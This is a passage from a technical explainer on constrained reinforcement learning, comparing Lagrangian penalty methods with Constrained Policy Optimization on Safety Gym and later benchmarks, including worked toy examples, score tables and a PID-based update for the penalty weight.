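| 2 | 0.05 | Fast | 50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | Fast | 50 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.15 | Slow | 10 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.12 | Fast | 50 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.17 | Slow | 10 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.14 | Fast | 50 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.19 | Slow | 10 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.16 | Slow | 10 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.13 | Fast | 50 | 0.18 |
| 11 | 0.18 | Slow | 10 | 0.15 |

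After episode 11, λ is back at 0.15, and the pattern of episodes 4 to 11 repeats. Each cycle of eight episodes has three fast ones and five slow ones, so the car drives fast 37.5% of the time. The average cost is 25 and the average return is 6.25, which is the highest return that any mix of fast and slow episodes can reach within the limit.

The average comes out right because λ keeps a running account of the excess. As long as λ doesn't hit its floor at zero, its value after K episodes is

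λ_K = λ_0 + η × (total cost so far − K × d)

The total excess is therefore (λ_K − λ_0) / η. In this example λ can't go above 0.2, because the car drives slowly whenever λ is 0.15 or more. So the total excess is at most 0.2 / 0.002 = 100 unsafe steps, however long the car drives, and over thousands of episodes the average excess per episode is almost zero. But most of the excess comes at the start, because λ has to grow before it deters unsafe driving. The first three episodes exceed the limit by 75 steps in total.

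A larger η shortens this first phase but causes a different problem. With η = 0.02, a fast episode raises λ by 0.5 and a slow one lowers it by 0.3. The car drives fast once, then slowly twice. The second slow episode would take λ to −0.1, so the rule resets it to 0 and the cycle repeats. The car therefore drives fast in only a third of episodes. Its average cost is 23.3 and its average return is 6, a little less than the limit would permit, because the reset discards part of the allowance that the slow episodes saved.

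The right η also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 raises the critical λ from 0.15 to 1.5. At η = 0.002, the car would then drive fast 30 times in a row before it first slowed down, and exceed the limit by 750 steps in total. So with the Lagrangian method the designer doesn't have to choose the weight λ, but she does have to choose how fast it changes, and choosing η involves part of the same difficulty as choosing a fixed penalty.

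When Stooke and colleagues multiplied the rewards on PointGoal1 by 0.1 and by 10, the course of learning differed dramatically unless they also rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient. According to SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents*, a summary of the code OpenAI released with the Safety Gym paper, the PPO variant in that code doesn't normalize rewards, so reward normalization wouldn't cancel out such a change of scale.

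The right mix of policies appears only across the whole sequence, so a single saved policy is a poor guide to what the method has achieved. If the designer stops training at a random point in the cycle, she has a three in eight chance of saving the fast policy, even though the average cost over the last eight episodes would be exactly 25. She could instead save the policies from a whole cycle and pick one at random for each episode, or keep updating λ while the car is in use, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proposed.

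### Why the cost oscillates

The car switches completely between fast and slow, which a neural network under a KL limit can't do in one update. If the network instead outputs a probability p of driving fast, and training changes p gradually, it might seem that p could settle at 0.375.

For this car it doesn't. The slope of L with respect to p is 6 − 40λ, so p rises while λ is below 0.15 and falls while λ is above it. Meanwhile λ rises whenever p is above 0.375. If p starts out too high, λ goes on rising until p has come all the way down to 0.375. At that moment the cost is exactly right, but λ is at its highest, and it pushes p well below the target. The same thing then happens in the other direction. For small steps we can write the two rules as rates of change:

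dp/dt = 6 − 40λ

dλ/dt = η(40p − 15)

Combining them gives

d²p/dt² = −1600η(p − 0.375)

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction, whose swings never die out.

Stooke and colleagues, building on an analysis that Platt and Barr published in 1988, show that only curvature in the return and the cost can damp the oscillations of the basic Lagrangian method. The car has no damping because its return and cost are both linear in p. In a task where each further unit of risk brings less reward than the last, there is some curvature, and the oscillations can shrink over time. The car is therefore a bad case, though perhaps not an unusual one. When Stooke and colleagues ran the basic method with PPO on Safety Gym, the cost oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most environments. In one run on DoggoButton1, cost and λ oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart throughout training,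 as we would expect from the equations for the car.

They also varied η on DoggoGoal2 from 0.0001 to 1. Larger values made the swings smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the agents earned less. The reason appears to be that λ then jumped between extremes, so that at many updates the policy learned almost nothing about reward. Theory pulls the other way. The proofs that Lagrangian methods converge require λ to change more slowly than the policy, and this lets many policies exceed the limit before the penalty takes full effect. (Stooke and colleagues respond by adding further terms to the λ rule.)

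### How CPO chooses its step

At each update, CPO would ideally search the neighbourhood of the current policy for the one with the highest return among those that meet the limit. But measuring a candidate's cost would mean running it, so CPO predicts the cost from data it already has:

predicted J_c(π) = J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

As in TRPO, the average is over states the old policy visited and actions the new policy would take. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an average cost advantage of 0.01 gives a predicted cost increase of 1.

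Even with this prediction, the search is too expensive for a large network. CPO therefore treats the advantage and the cost as straight lines near the current parameters, and the KL divergence as a quadratic. If x is the change in the parameters, the problem becomes:

maximise g·x, subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here g is the direction in which the reward advantage rises fastest, b is the same for cost, and c = J_c(π_k) − d is the current excess over the limit. The matrix H measures how sensitive the policy's action probabilities are to each parameter. The KL limit restricts the new parameters to an ellipsoid around the current ones, and the cost limit excludes the part of the ellipsoid on one side of a plane. CPO moves as far as it can in the direction g within the region that remains.

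The solution has the form

x = H⁻¹(g − λb) / μ

where λ is the multiplier on the cost limit and μ the multiplier on the KL limit. (The 2017 paper writes ν for the first and λ for the second.) The expression g − λb is the gradient of reward minus λ times cost, so CPO too ends up taking a penalised step. To find λ and μ it solves the dual problem, which has only two unknowns when there is one cost limit, even if the policy has thousands of parameters. Achiam and colleagues give an exact formula for that case. They don't compute H⁻¹ in full, because it is far too large. In the networks that Ray and colleagues used, the weights between the two hidden layers alone number 65,536, and the matrix for these would have over four billion entries. An iterative procedure called the conjugate gradient method approximates the products H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b instead.

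A toy policy with two parameters shows how λ responds. The KL limit confines the parameter change x to a circle of radius 1. Raising either parameter by one unit adds 1 to the reward objective. Raising the first also adds 1 to the cost, while raising the second leaves the cost unchanged.

| Excess c | Step x | λ | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | +0.71 |
| −0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.25 | +0.6 |
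| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| +0.6 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.75 | −0.6 |
| +1.2 | (−1, 0) | none | −1 |

With plenty of room, the cost limit makes no difference and CPO takes the ordinary TRPO step. With slightly less room, it uses up exactly what is left. At the limit, it improves the reward only in ways that leave the cost alone, and above the limit it gives up some reward to bring the cost back down in a single update. In the last row no step in the circle can bring the cost down by 1.2, so the problem has no solution. CPO then ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost as fast as the KL limit permits:

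x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

As the required reduction approaches the largest one possible, λ grows without bound and the ordinary solution converges to this recovery step.

Because the proposed step is based on approximations, CPO checks it before updating the policy. It uses the batch to estimate the new policy's cost and whether its KL divergence from the old policy is within the limit, and shortens the step until both pass. This backtracking line search catches errors that come from treating curves as straight lines, but not errors in the cost prediction, because it uses the same prediction.

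Recovery may be needed from the start of training, because a randomly initialised policy may exceed the limit. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the same procedure whether or not the current policy meets the limit. Their variant first takes the TRPO step for reward, then moves to the closest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. They prove a bound on the cost after each update, but the bound is weaker the further the policy was over the limit before the update.

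### How much CPO's guarantee is worth

Achiam and colleagues proved a worst-case bound on the cost after a CPO update:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

ε measures how much the expected future cost changes, on average, when the new policy chooses one action in a state and the old policy chooses all the later ones. It is the size of this change in the state where it is largest. The bound is needed because CPO predicts the new policy's cost from states the old policy visited. The new policy acts slightly differently, so it can reach other states and may incur costs there that the prediction missed. The KL limit caps the difference between the policies at each step, but small differences add up over an episode, which is why 1 − γ appears squared.

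Let γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. These aren't extreme values: an ε of 0.1 means that in the worst state, the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost by a tenth of an unsafe step. Then

√0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.01² ≈ 140

So the theorem allows the discounted cost to exceed the limit by about 140. The limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, spread evenly, is a discounted cost of about 2.5. Since each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so even a robot that was unsafe at every step would satisfy the bound.

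Reducing the permitted excess to 1 with the same ε would require a δ of about 0.0000005, roughly 20,000 times smaller. In practice, the step wouldn't have to be quite that small, because ε would also shrink if the new policy acted almost exactly like the old one, but it would still be too small for useful training. Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that adds the possible error to the predicted cost. This update provably stays within the limit if the first policy does. Because its steps would be tiny at discount factors close to 1, they drop the extra term and rely on the KL limit.

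The bound also assumes that the algorithm solves its problem exactly, with exact advantages, and it doesn't cover the recovery step. The 2017 experiments compensated for the approximations with the padded cost C⁺, but Ray and colleagues left out the learned predictor used to compute the padding. So in their experiments, CPO had neither a useful theoretical guarantee nor the safety margin its inventors had recommended. CPO may still stay close to the limit, because typical behaviour can be far from a worst-case bound, but only experiments can show how safe it is during training.

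### Fresh and accumulated penalties

Although they are derived differently, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO both move the policy along H⁻¹(g − λb), subject to the same kind of KL limit. The main difference is how they set λ. TRPO-Lagrangian carries λ over from one update to the next and adjusts it by the latest excess over the cost limit, while CPO computes a new λ at each update from the current batch alone. In the 2017 CPO paper, Achiam and colleagues gave their Lagrangian baseline the same trust-region updates as CPO to isolate this difference.

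Because CPO computes λ afresh, it doesn't need a starting value or a step size for λ, and it doesn't depend on the scale of the reward: multiplying all rewards by 10 makes CPO's λ and μ 10 times larger too, and the step stays the same. CPO can also raise the penalty as soon as it needs to, whereas the Lagrangian baseline's λ on Ant-Circle was far too small when the ant learned to run. Starting with a high λ isn't a good remedy. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial value of 1,000 on two tasks with a simple point robot, and it kept the cost within the limit but could substantially reduce the return. A high initial value might not have helped the ant anyway, since λ could have fallen again by the time the ant learned to run.

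The Lagrangian method can correct a persistent error that CPO can't, because λ accumulates past errors. Suppose that CPO's prediction is always too optimistic, so that each new policy costs 5 more than predicted. Starting at the limit of 25, CPO chooses a policy with a predicted cost of 25, and the measured cost is 30. At the next update, it tries to remove the excess of 5 by choosing another policy with a predicted cost of 25, and the measured cost is 30 again. The cost stays at 30 indefinitely, because each update responds only to the latest excess. The Lagrangian method doesn't use a prediction to set λ. If its measured cost were stuck at 30, λ would rise by 5η at every update until the cost came down. Stooke and colleagues make the same point in terms of control engineering, where a controller needs a term that adds up past errors to remove a steady one.

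## What did the 2019 comparison measure, and what did it find?

Before Safety Gym, the published evidence favoured CPO. Achiam and colleagues introduced the algorithm in 2017 and found that it kept to the cost limit better than a Lagrangian method they called primal-dual optimization (PDO). The Safety Gym experiments reversed this result two years later.

### The 2017 comparison

Achiam and colleagues used two tasks: Circle, from their fixed-penalty experiment, and Gather, in which a robot earns 10 for each green apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each red bomb. They trained a point robot and the four-legged ant on both tasks, and a simple humanoid on Circle only. Of these five environments, the two with the point robot were run with five random seeds each and the other three with ten each. A seed fixes the random numbers in a run, so comparing runs with different seeds shows how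 much of a result is luck. Some of the cost limits were strict. The point robot's Gather map held two apples and eight bombs, and the limit allowed about one bomb every ten episodes.

Achiam and colleagues tried two step sizes for PDO's λ and reported results for the better one. CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five environments, and almost exactly to the limit in the two point environments. PDO usually ended training within the limit, but it often overshot or overcorrected before then, as in the spike on Ant-Circle. CPO controlled cost better than PDO without sacrificing return.

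In four of the five environments, the plots show the padded cost C⁺ that both algorithms constrained, not the actual number of unsafe steps. A separate test measured the actual cost with and without padding in the constraint. CPO nearly met the limit without padding, and padding almost completely made up for its approximation errors.

Yinlam Chow and colleagues also warned, in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), that the Lagrangian method is easy to implement but often violates constraints while the agent learns, so it may not suit problems where safety during training is crucial.

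### The 2019 experiment

Ray and colleagues ran five algorithms on all 18 of Safety Gym's constrained environments. They trained PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO to keep cost under the limit of 25. Ordinary PPO and TRPO received no information about cost and were included to check that the tasks were hard enough. If PPO had stayed under the limit anyway, the environments would have been too easy to test a constrained algorithm.

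Doggo trained for 100 million steps, ten times as long as Point and Car. With three seeds per environment, the comparison took 270 training runs and almost 11 billion simulated steps. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand until it performed reasonably well. They ran CPO without the padding used in 2017, so it constrained the plain count of unsafe steps, as the Lagrangian methods did.

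They tracked three quantities:

- the average return per episode, J_r
- the average cost per episode, J_c
- the cost rate, ρ, which is all the cost incurred since training began divided by all the steps taken

The cost rate summarizes safety throughout training in one number, while the return and cost at the end of training describe only the final policy. With 1,000 steps per episode, a cost limit of 25 corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. Several earlier papers, including the 2017 CPO paper, had instead judged safety during training by comparing learning curves and preferring the method with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit.

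Ray and colleagues expected their choice of cost rate to be controversial, because they could have used the total cost or counted only the cost above the limit. They chose it mainly because a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events. The same is true of total cost, but it grows with the length of the run, which makes long and short runs hard to compare. They rejected counting only the excess because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk, whether or not they fall below the limit.

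They also acknowledged two weaknesses in the cost rate. A run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady run, although the steady run is clearly preferable. A long run can also make early harm look smaller. For example, if an agent is unsafe in 10% of its first million steps and 2% of all later ones, its cost rate is 0.06 after two million steps but only 0.028 after ten million, even though the early harm is unchanged.

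### Putting 18 environments on one scale

A return of 5 is high on PointPush2 and low on DoggoGoal1, so averaging raw returns would give some environments far more weight than others. Ray and colleagues therefore compared every run with unconstrained PPO in the same environment:

return score = J_r / J_r(PPO)

violation score = max(0, J_c − 25) / (J_c(PPO) − 25)

cost-rate score = ρ / ρ(PPO)

PPO scores 1 on all three. (A tiny minimum value for the denominator of the violation score prevents division by zero if PPO itself meets the limit.)

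Suppose PPO finishes with a cost of 55, which is 30 over the limit of 25. An agent with a cost of 40 is 15 over, so its violation score is 15/30 = 0.5. An agent with a cost of 70 would score 1.5, and one at or below the limit would score 0.

The violation score can't go below zero, so a run under the cost limit doesn't cancel out a run over it. If one run ends at a cost of 22 and another at 28, their average cost is exactly the limit of 25, but their violation scores are 0 and 0.1, which average 0.05. An algorithm whose cost hovers around the limit will therefore have a small positive score, which is why Ray and colleagues ask for an average score that is zero or "within noise of zero".

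Ray and colleagues ranked agents by two rules. Any agent that exceeds the cost limit is worse than every agent that meets it, whatever their returns. Between two agents that meet the limit after equal amounts of training, one is better if it is at least as good on both return and cost rate and strictly better on one of them. If one has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate, neither is better. They compared algorithms the same way, using averages, but noted that other rules may suit other situations.

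The first rule follows from treating safety as a constraint. Under this rule, an agent with a cost of 24 and no reward ranks above an agent with a cost of 26 that does the task very well.

### The results

These are the scores at the end of training, averaged over all 18 environments and three seeds:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
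| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO removed only about two fifths of PPO's excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. If PPO finished at a cost of 100, CPO's average violation score would correspond to a cost of about 69, and TRPO-Lagrangian's to about 26. Ray and colleagues reported that CPO failed to fully meet the limit in virtually every environment, while the Lagrangian methods enforced it "more-or-less reliably". However, both Lagrangian methods stayed above the limit in later experiments in *SteinGate* (2026), a paper on a newer constrained method.

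CPO incurred more cost than the Lagrangian methods over the whole of training, as well as in its final policy. Its cost rate was about 65% of PPO's, while theirs was about 25%. We can't tell from these relative figures whether the average training episode met the limit. If PPO's cost rate in some environment were 0.1, the target of 0.025 would correspond to a score of 0.25. PPO-Lagrangian's average would just meet that target, and TRPO-Lagrangian's would just miss it.

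None of the five algorithms could have brought the cost rate close to zero. They learn only from recent experience and don't build a model that could predict danger, so, as Ray and colleagues point out, they have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

The averages conceal large differences between the robots:

| Algorithm | Point: return | Point: violation | Car: return | Car: violation | Doggo: return | Doggo: violation |
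|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.436 | 0.975 | 1.158 | 0.909 | 0.688 | 1.513 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 | 0.054 | 0.373 | 0.004 | 0.0 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.014 | 0.374 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| CPO | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

Doggo accounts for about 60% of CPO's average violation. On that robot, CPO's final policies exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than PPO's, although PPO was trained without using cost, and they earned little more than half as much reward. On Point and Car, CPO's violation score was about 0.36, which is much lower but still far too high to be explained by noise around the limit.

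The Lagrangian methods stayed within the limit on Doggo but made almost no progress on the tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's average return was 0.0, and TRPO-Lagrangian's was about 5% of PPO's. A robot that never moved would also get zero return, and it would meet the limit in an environment without moving obstacles. Ordinary PPO and TRPO learned to walk and reach goals with Doggo, and the Lagrangian methods found policies with worthwhile returns for Point in several environments. The difficulty therefore seems to be learning to walk and stay safe at the same time. Ray and colleagues concluded that such tasks need better algorithms.

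Adding obstacles also reduced the return. TRPO-Lagrangian's average fell from 0.509 in the nine level 1 environments to 0.153 at level 2, and PPO-Lagrangian's fell from 0.354 to 0.126. CPO's violation score fell too, from 0.757 to 0.428, but CPO didn't necessarily come closer to the limit. PPO's cost is much higher at level 2, so the same excess over the limit produces a smaller score. For example, if PPO's cost were 75 at level 1 and 200 at level 2, CPO's scores would correspond to costs of about 63 and 100.

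### In what sense the Lagrangian methods won

OpenAI's release post said that Lagrangian methods were "surprisingly better than CPO, overturning a previous result in the field". Stooke and colleagues later wrote, more mildly, that these methods did "as well or better".

The Lagrangian methods were better at meeting the limit but gave up most of the return to do it, while CPO kept most of the return and broke the limit. Under the ranking rule, the Lagrangian methods clearly win, because return counts only once an agent has met the limit. Someone who weighed return against violation could reach the opposite verdict. If the violation score were multiplied by a fixed weight and subtracted from the return score, CPO would beat TRPO-Lagrangian for any weight below about 0.79. The Lagrangian methods' win therefore depends on accepting the argument for constraints. A designer with a strict limit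 has no use for CPO's extra return, because she couldn't use the policies that earned it.

Losing two thirds or three quarters of PPO's return may also be less serious than it sounds, because PPO got that return partly by driving through hazards, and nobody knows how much return is possible in these environments within the limit. But some of the loss was avoidable. On Point, TRPO-Lagrangian's return was over 60% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's, with a smaller violation and a slightly lower cost rate, so the safety constraint alone can't explain PPO-Lagrangian's low return there. Across all 18 environments, neither of the two is better under the ranking rule, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate.

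TRPO-Lagrangian is the closest match for CPO because the two differ mainly in how they set λ, while PPO-Lagrangian also uses a different policy update. TRPO is a better baseline for this pair than PPO because it shows what the same kind of update achieves without a constraint. On average, CPO's return score was 72% of TRPO's, and its violation score was 52% of TRPO's. For TRPO-Lagrangian, the figures were 30% and under 2%. On the Point robot's tasks, CPO's return score of 1.005 was about the same as PPO's but 30% below TRPO's 1.436, so a comparison with PPO alone would hide the return lost under the constraint.

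The pattern held however Ray and colleagues grouped the environments. They reported averages for each robot, each level, the full set, and a group of six environments they recommended to researchers with limited computing power. TRPO-Lagrangian's violation score was at most 0.025 in every grouping, while CPO's was at least 0.35.

### Why CPO failed

Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's excess cost to approximation errors in the algorithm, and inferred that the Safety Gym environments were harder than those on which CPO had been tested before. Achiam's thesis explains the reasoning more fully. CPO limits the predicted cost of the new policy, and the results indicated that it kept this prediction within the limit. Because the measured cost was still too high, Achiam surmised that the prediction was wrong.

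A steady prediction error would explain both results. It would keep CPO over the limit, as in the earlier example, while TRPO-Lagrangian's λ would keep rising until the cost came down. Ray and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. For instance, they reported no runs that checked whether smaller policy steps, which should make the prediction more accurate, brought CPO closer to the limit.

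The missing padding could also help explain the violations. CPO had nearly met its limits without padding in 2017, which suggests that leaving it out wouldn't cause such large violations on its own. But a safety margin matters more when predictions are worse, so leaving out the padding would have had a larger effect if the new environments were harder to predict.

Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and cautioned that the results shouldn't be taken as the best each class of algorithm could do. OpenAI also called the results preliminary. One of CPO's inventors helped run the experiment, so CPO probably wasn't treated carelessly, but that is no substitute for a systematic search over settings. The experiment also used only three seeds per environment, although chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that appears in every group of environments.

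The two studies' results on Lagrangian methods conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In 2017, PDO usually met the limit by the end of training but was criticized for spikes along the way. The 2019 violation score covers only the end of training, and a cost rate can hide spikes by averaging them with quieter periods. So the Lagrangian methods may have kept overshooting in Safety Gym and still scored well. The studies do contradict each other on CPO, which held the limit in all five of the earlier environments and missed it in nearly all of the 18 new ones. The robots, the tasks, the size of the networks and the cost that CPO constrained all changed between the two studies, and the 2019 experiment can't separate their effects.

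## Has the finding held up since 2019?

Ray and colleagues' finding has three parts: Lagrangian methods reliably keep cost within the limit, CPO does not, and a method as simple as adjusting one penalty weight is good enough to be the standard approach. Later experiments mostly confirm that CPO exceeds the limit on navigation tasks, but they show that Lagrangian methods also exceed it fairly often. How well Lagrangian methods stay within the limit depends heavily on the implementation and on how fast λ changes.

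### Rerunning the original environments

Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale when they released Safety-Gymnasium in 2023. They tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments, including updated versions of Safety Gym's original 18, and kept the cost limit at 25. They used SafePO, their own library of implementations. The table covers the 18 shared environments and applies the 2019 violation formula to the 2023 costs.

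| Algorithm | Environments over the limit, 2023 | Average cost, 2023 | Violation score, 2023 | Violation score, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8 of 18 | 20.6 | 0.12 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 of 18 | 24.9 | 0.15 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 11 of 18 | 25.8 | 0.18 | 0.593 |

The ranking was the same in 2023 as in 2019, but the gap was much smaller. In 2019, CPO's violation score was over 20 times as high as either Lagrangian method's. In 2023, it was about 20% higher than TRPO-Lagrangian's, because CPO had improved a lot and the Lagrangian methods had gotten worse.

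The 2023 scores, however, depend heavily on single environments. More than half of CPO's score comes from DoggoPush2, and about two thirds of TRPO-Lagrangian's comes from PointPush2. In both environments, ordinary PPO exceeds the limit only slightly, so the formula divides by a small number. The number of environments in which each algorithm met the limit is a more reliable measure, and it shows that CPO's results changed mostly on the Doggo robot. In 2019, CPO's final policies on Doggo exceeded the limit by more than PPO's did. In 2023, they met it in five of six environments, though in most of those the robot earned very little reward. On Point and Car, CPO exceeded the limit in 10 of 12 environments, compared with 8 for PPO-Lagrangian and 7 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

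As before, PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit in all six Doggo environments and never earned more than 9% of PPO's return.

Ji and colleagues also ran six tasks in which a simulated body, such as a humanoid or a one-legged hopper, earns reward for running and incurs cost for breaking a speed limit. CPO met the limit on all six. PPO-Lagrangian missed it once, narrowly, and TRPO-Lagrangian missed it twice, once with a cost of 60. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian each earned about 55% of PPO's return. So CPO can keep to a limit, as it did in 2017. It probably did so here because speed depends on the robot's own motion, whereas the cost of a navigation episode also depends on where the simulator placed the hazards. Cost estimates from a small batch of episodes are therefore noisier in navigation, and Ji and colleagues report that performance oscillates more on the more random tasks.

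They judge CPO more favourably, concluding that second-order algorithms (those that use the matrix H, like TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO) earn less on the speed tasks but do better in navigation, with similar rewards and fewer violations. Their reported costs don't support the claim of fewer violations. Across their 40 navigation environments, which add two robots and a Circle task to the original set, CPO exceeded the cost limit in 25, TRPO-Lagrangian in 21 and PPO-Lagrangian, a first-order method, in 15. The second-order methods did earn more on the 20 navigation environments at level 1, where CPO averaged 67% of PPO's return and TRPO-Lagrangian 64%, against 36% for PPO-Lagrangian.

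CPO does look better at keeping costs close to the limit during training. PPO-Lagrangian spent more time both far above the limit and far below it. Achiam and colleagues criticized their Lagrangian baseline for the same problem in 2017.

### Code or tasks?

A check in the same 2023 paper helps explain the narrower gap. Ji and colleagues ran OpenAI's original code alongside SafePO on ten tasks, four of them navigation tasks. The table gives the final cost on those four as a multiple of the limit, so anything above 1 is a violation.

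| Environment | CPO: OpenAI code | CPO: SafePO | TRPO-Lag.: OpenAI code | TRPO-Lag.: SafePO | PPO-Lag.: OpenAI code | PPO-Lag.: SafePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.99 | 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.50 |
| PointButton1 | 3.01 | 1.61 | 0.92 | 1.29 | 0.96 | 1.32 |
| CarGoal1 | 2.49 | 1.63 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| CarButton1 | 3.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

Runs with OpenAI's code almost fully reproduce the 2019 result. CPO's cost is two to nearly four times the limit, while the Lagrangian methods stay within it in seven of eight cases and exceed it by 4% in the other. With SafePO, on the same tasks, CPO comes closer to the limit and the Lagrangian methods exceed it in five of eight cases. The updated environments can't explain the difference, so the cause must be the code or its settings, but the comparison doesn't separate the two.

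CPO's lower cost in SafePO also came with lower reward. On PointButton1 its return fell from 70% of PPO's to 12%, and on CarButton1 from 34% to 8%. PointGoal1 was the only task where it cut its cost sharply and kept nearly all of its return. Ji and colleagues rate their CPO well above OpenAI's because they divide average reward by average cost over the ten tasks, which gives 0.56 for theirs and 0.27 for OpenAI's. That ratio lets higher reward make up for higher cost, which the constrained view does not allow. Under the 2019 ranking rule, both versions and a third CPO implementation that the paper tested fail on all four navigation tasks.

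Three groups implemented CPO independently, and all three versions exceeded the cost limit on every one of these tasks. This is the best evidence that CPO has a real problem staying within the limit. The evidence that the Lagrangian methods are reliable is weaker, because it depends on the implementation.

### GUARD and a limit of zero

In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) built another benchmark on Safety Gym, with eight robots, including a drone and two arms, and 72 predefined test suites. They controlled more of the comparison than most studies. Every algorithm is based on TRPO, with the same network size and KL limit, and they tuned λ's learning rate (the step size η). PPO-Lagrangian is absent, so differences between PPO and TRPO don't affect the results.

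Zhao and colleagues' findings agree with those from 2019. Across four representative suites, Lagrangian methods were the safest but lost a lot of reward on complicated robots. CPO and its projection-based variant, PCPO, kept reward close to unconstrained TRPO's but were less safe, particularly on those robots. They point out that this matches OpenAI's Doggo results. Compared with CPO, PCPO made the drone much safer, but elsewhere it often left the robot slightly less safe, and on the six-joint arm it lowered reward without improving safety.

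But GUARD sets the cost limit to zero, and this changes what the λ rule does. With d = 0 the update becomes

λ ← λ + ηJ_c

and because cost is never negative, λ can only rise. The method turns into a penalty that keeps growing until violations stop, which is also the case in which a large enough penalty gives the right policy in theory. So it is not surprising that TRPO-Lagrangian came out safe and somewhat short of reward. GUARD is good evidence that Lagrangian methods push cost down harder than CPO does. It can't tell us whether they would settle at 25 if asked to. Neither family reached zero violations.

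### Later explanations of CPO's overshoot

The 2019 experiment did not establish where CPO's prediction errors came from. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) lists three sources: noise from the finite batch, the linear and quadratic Taylor approximations, and the approximate inverse of H.

Yang and colleagues examined the last of these in an appendix to their paper on PCPO, which relies on the same calculation. They found H to be ill-conditioned, meaning that it stretches some directions far more than others. As a result, the iterative procedure converges slowly and leaves a sizeable error in the step meant to reduce cost. When they ran the procedure for 20 iterations instead of 10, the error shrank and the policy satisfied the constraint better. This directly demonstrates that numerical error causes violations, though in the closely related PCPO rather than in CPO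 itself.

The Taylor approximations and the matrix inverse can't be the whole explanation. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* proposes FOCOPS, an algorithm that avoids both, and reports that it outperforms CPO. In Ji and colleagues' tests, however, the original FOCOPS code exceeded the limit on all four navigation tasks, by factors of 1.5 to 6, and SafePO's version exceeded it on three. FOCOPS differs from CPO in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two approximations. Still, if they were the main problem, removing them should have helped more. The remaining explanations are noise in the batch and CPO's use of states visited by the old policy to predict a new policy's cost.

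Theory has not closed that gap. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO's worst-case bound to a new kind of constraint, but the new bound still loosens with the square of 1 / (1 − γ), as the 2017 bound does. It also doesn't account for any error in estimating advantages and costs from samples, which a noisy navigation task makes worse.

A more practical response is to stop CPO from choosing policies right at the cost limit. When reward and cost conflict, CPO picks a policy whose predicted cost equals the limit, so any underestimate becomes a violation. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) introduces C-TRPO, which changes how the distance between policies is measured so that the region it can search contains only safe policies. Moves towards the limit count as longer than moves away from it, and the policy changes more slowly as it gets close. The paper reports competitive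 returns with smaller violations than common alternatives, using no more computation than CPO.

C-TRPO also has to estimate costs, so it can still exceed the cost limit. According to *CSPO* (2026), it then takes a recovery step, as CPO does. The padded cost in the 2017 experiments served the same purpose as C-TRPO's cautious updates.

### Treating λ as a controller

The Lagrangian methods have their own well-known fault, the swings in cost that the delivery car showed. Stooke and colleagues traced these to the fact that λ depends only on accumulated excess. In the language of control engineering, the standard update is an integral controller. Cruise controls and thermostats commonly add two further terms, one for the present error and one for how fast the error is changing, and the full combination is called PID control (proportional, integral, derivative). Stooke and colleagues applied it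 to λ:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Δ is the current excess J_c − d. I is the running sum of past excesses, which never goes below zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if cost fell. The user picks the gains K_P, K_I and K_D. When K_P = K_D = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary method, with K_I as its learning rate.

Suppose the limit is 25, K_I is 0.001, the other two gains are 0.01, and the running sum starts at 100. Cost then climbs to 45 and comes back down:

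| Update | Cost | Integral part | Proportional part | Derivative part | PID λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
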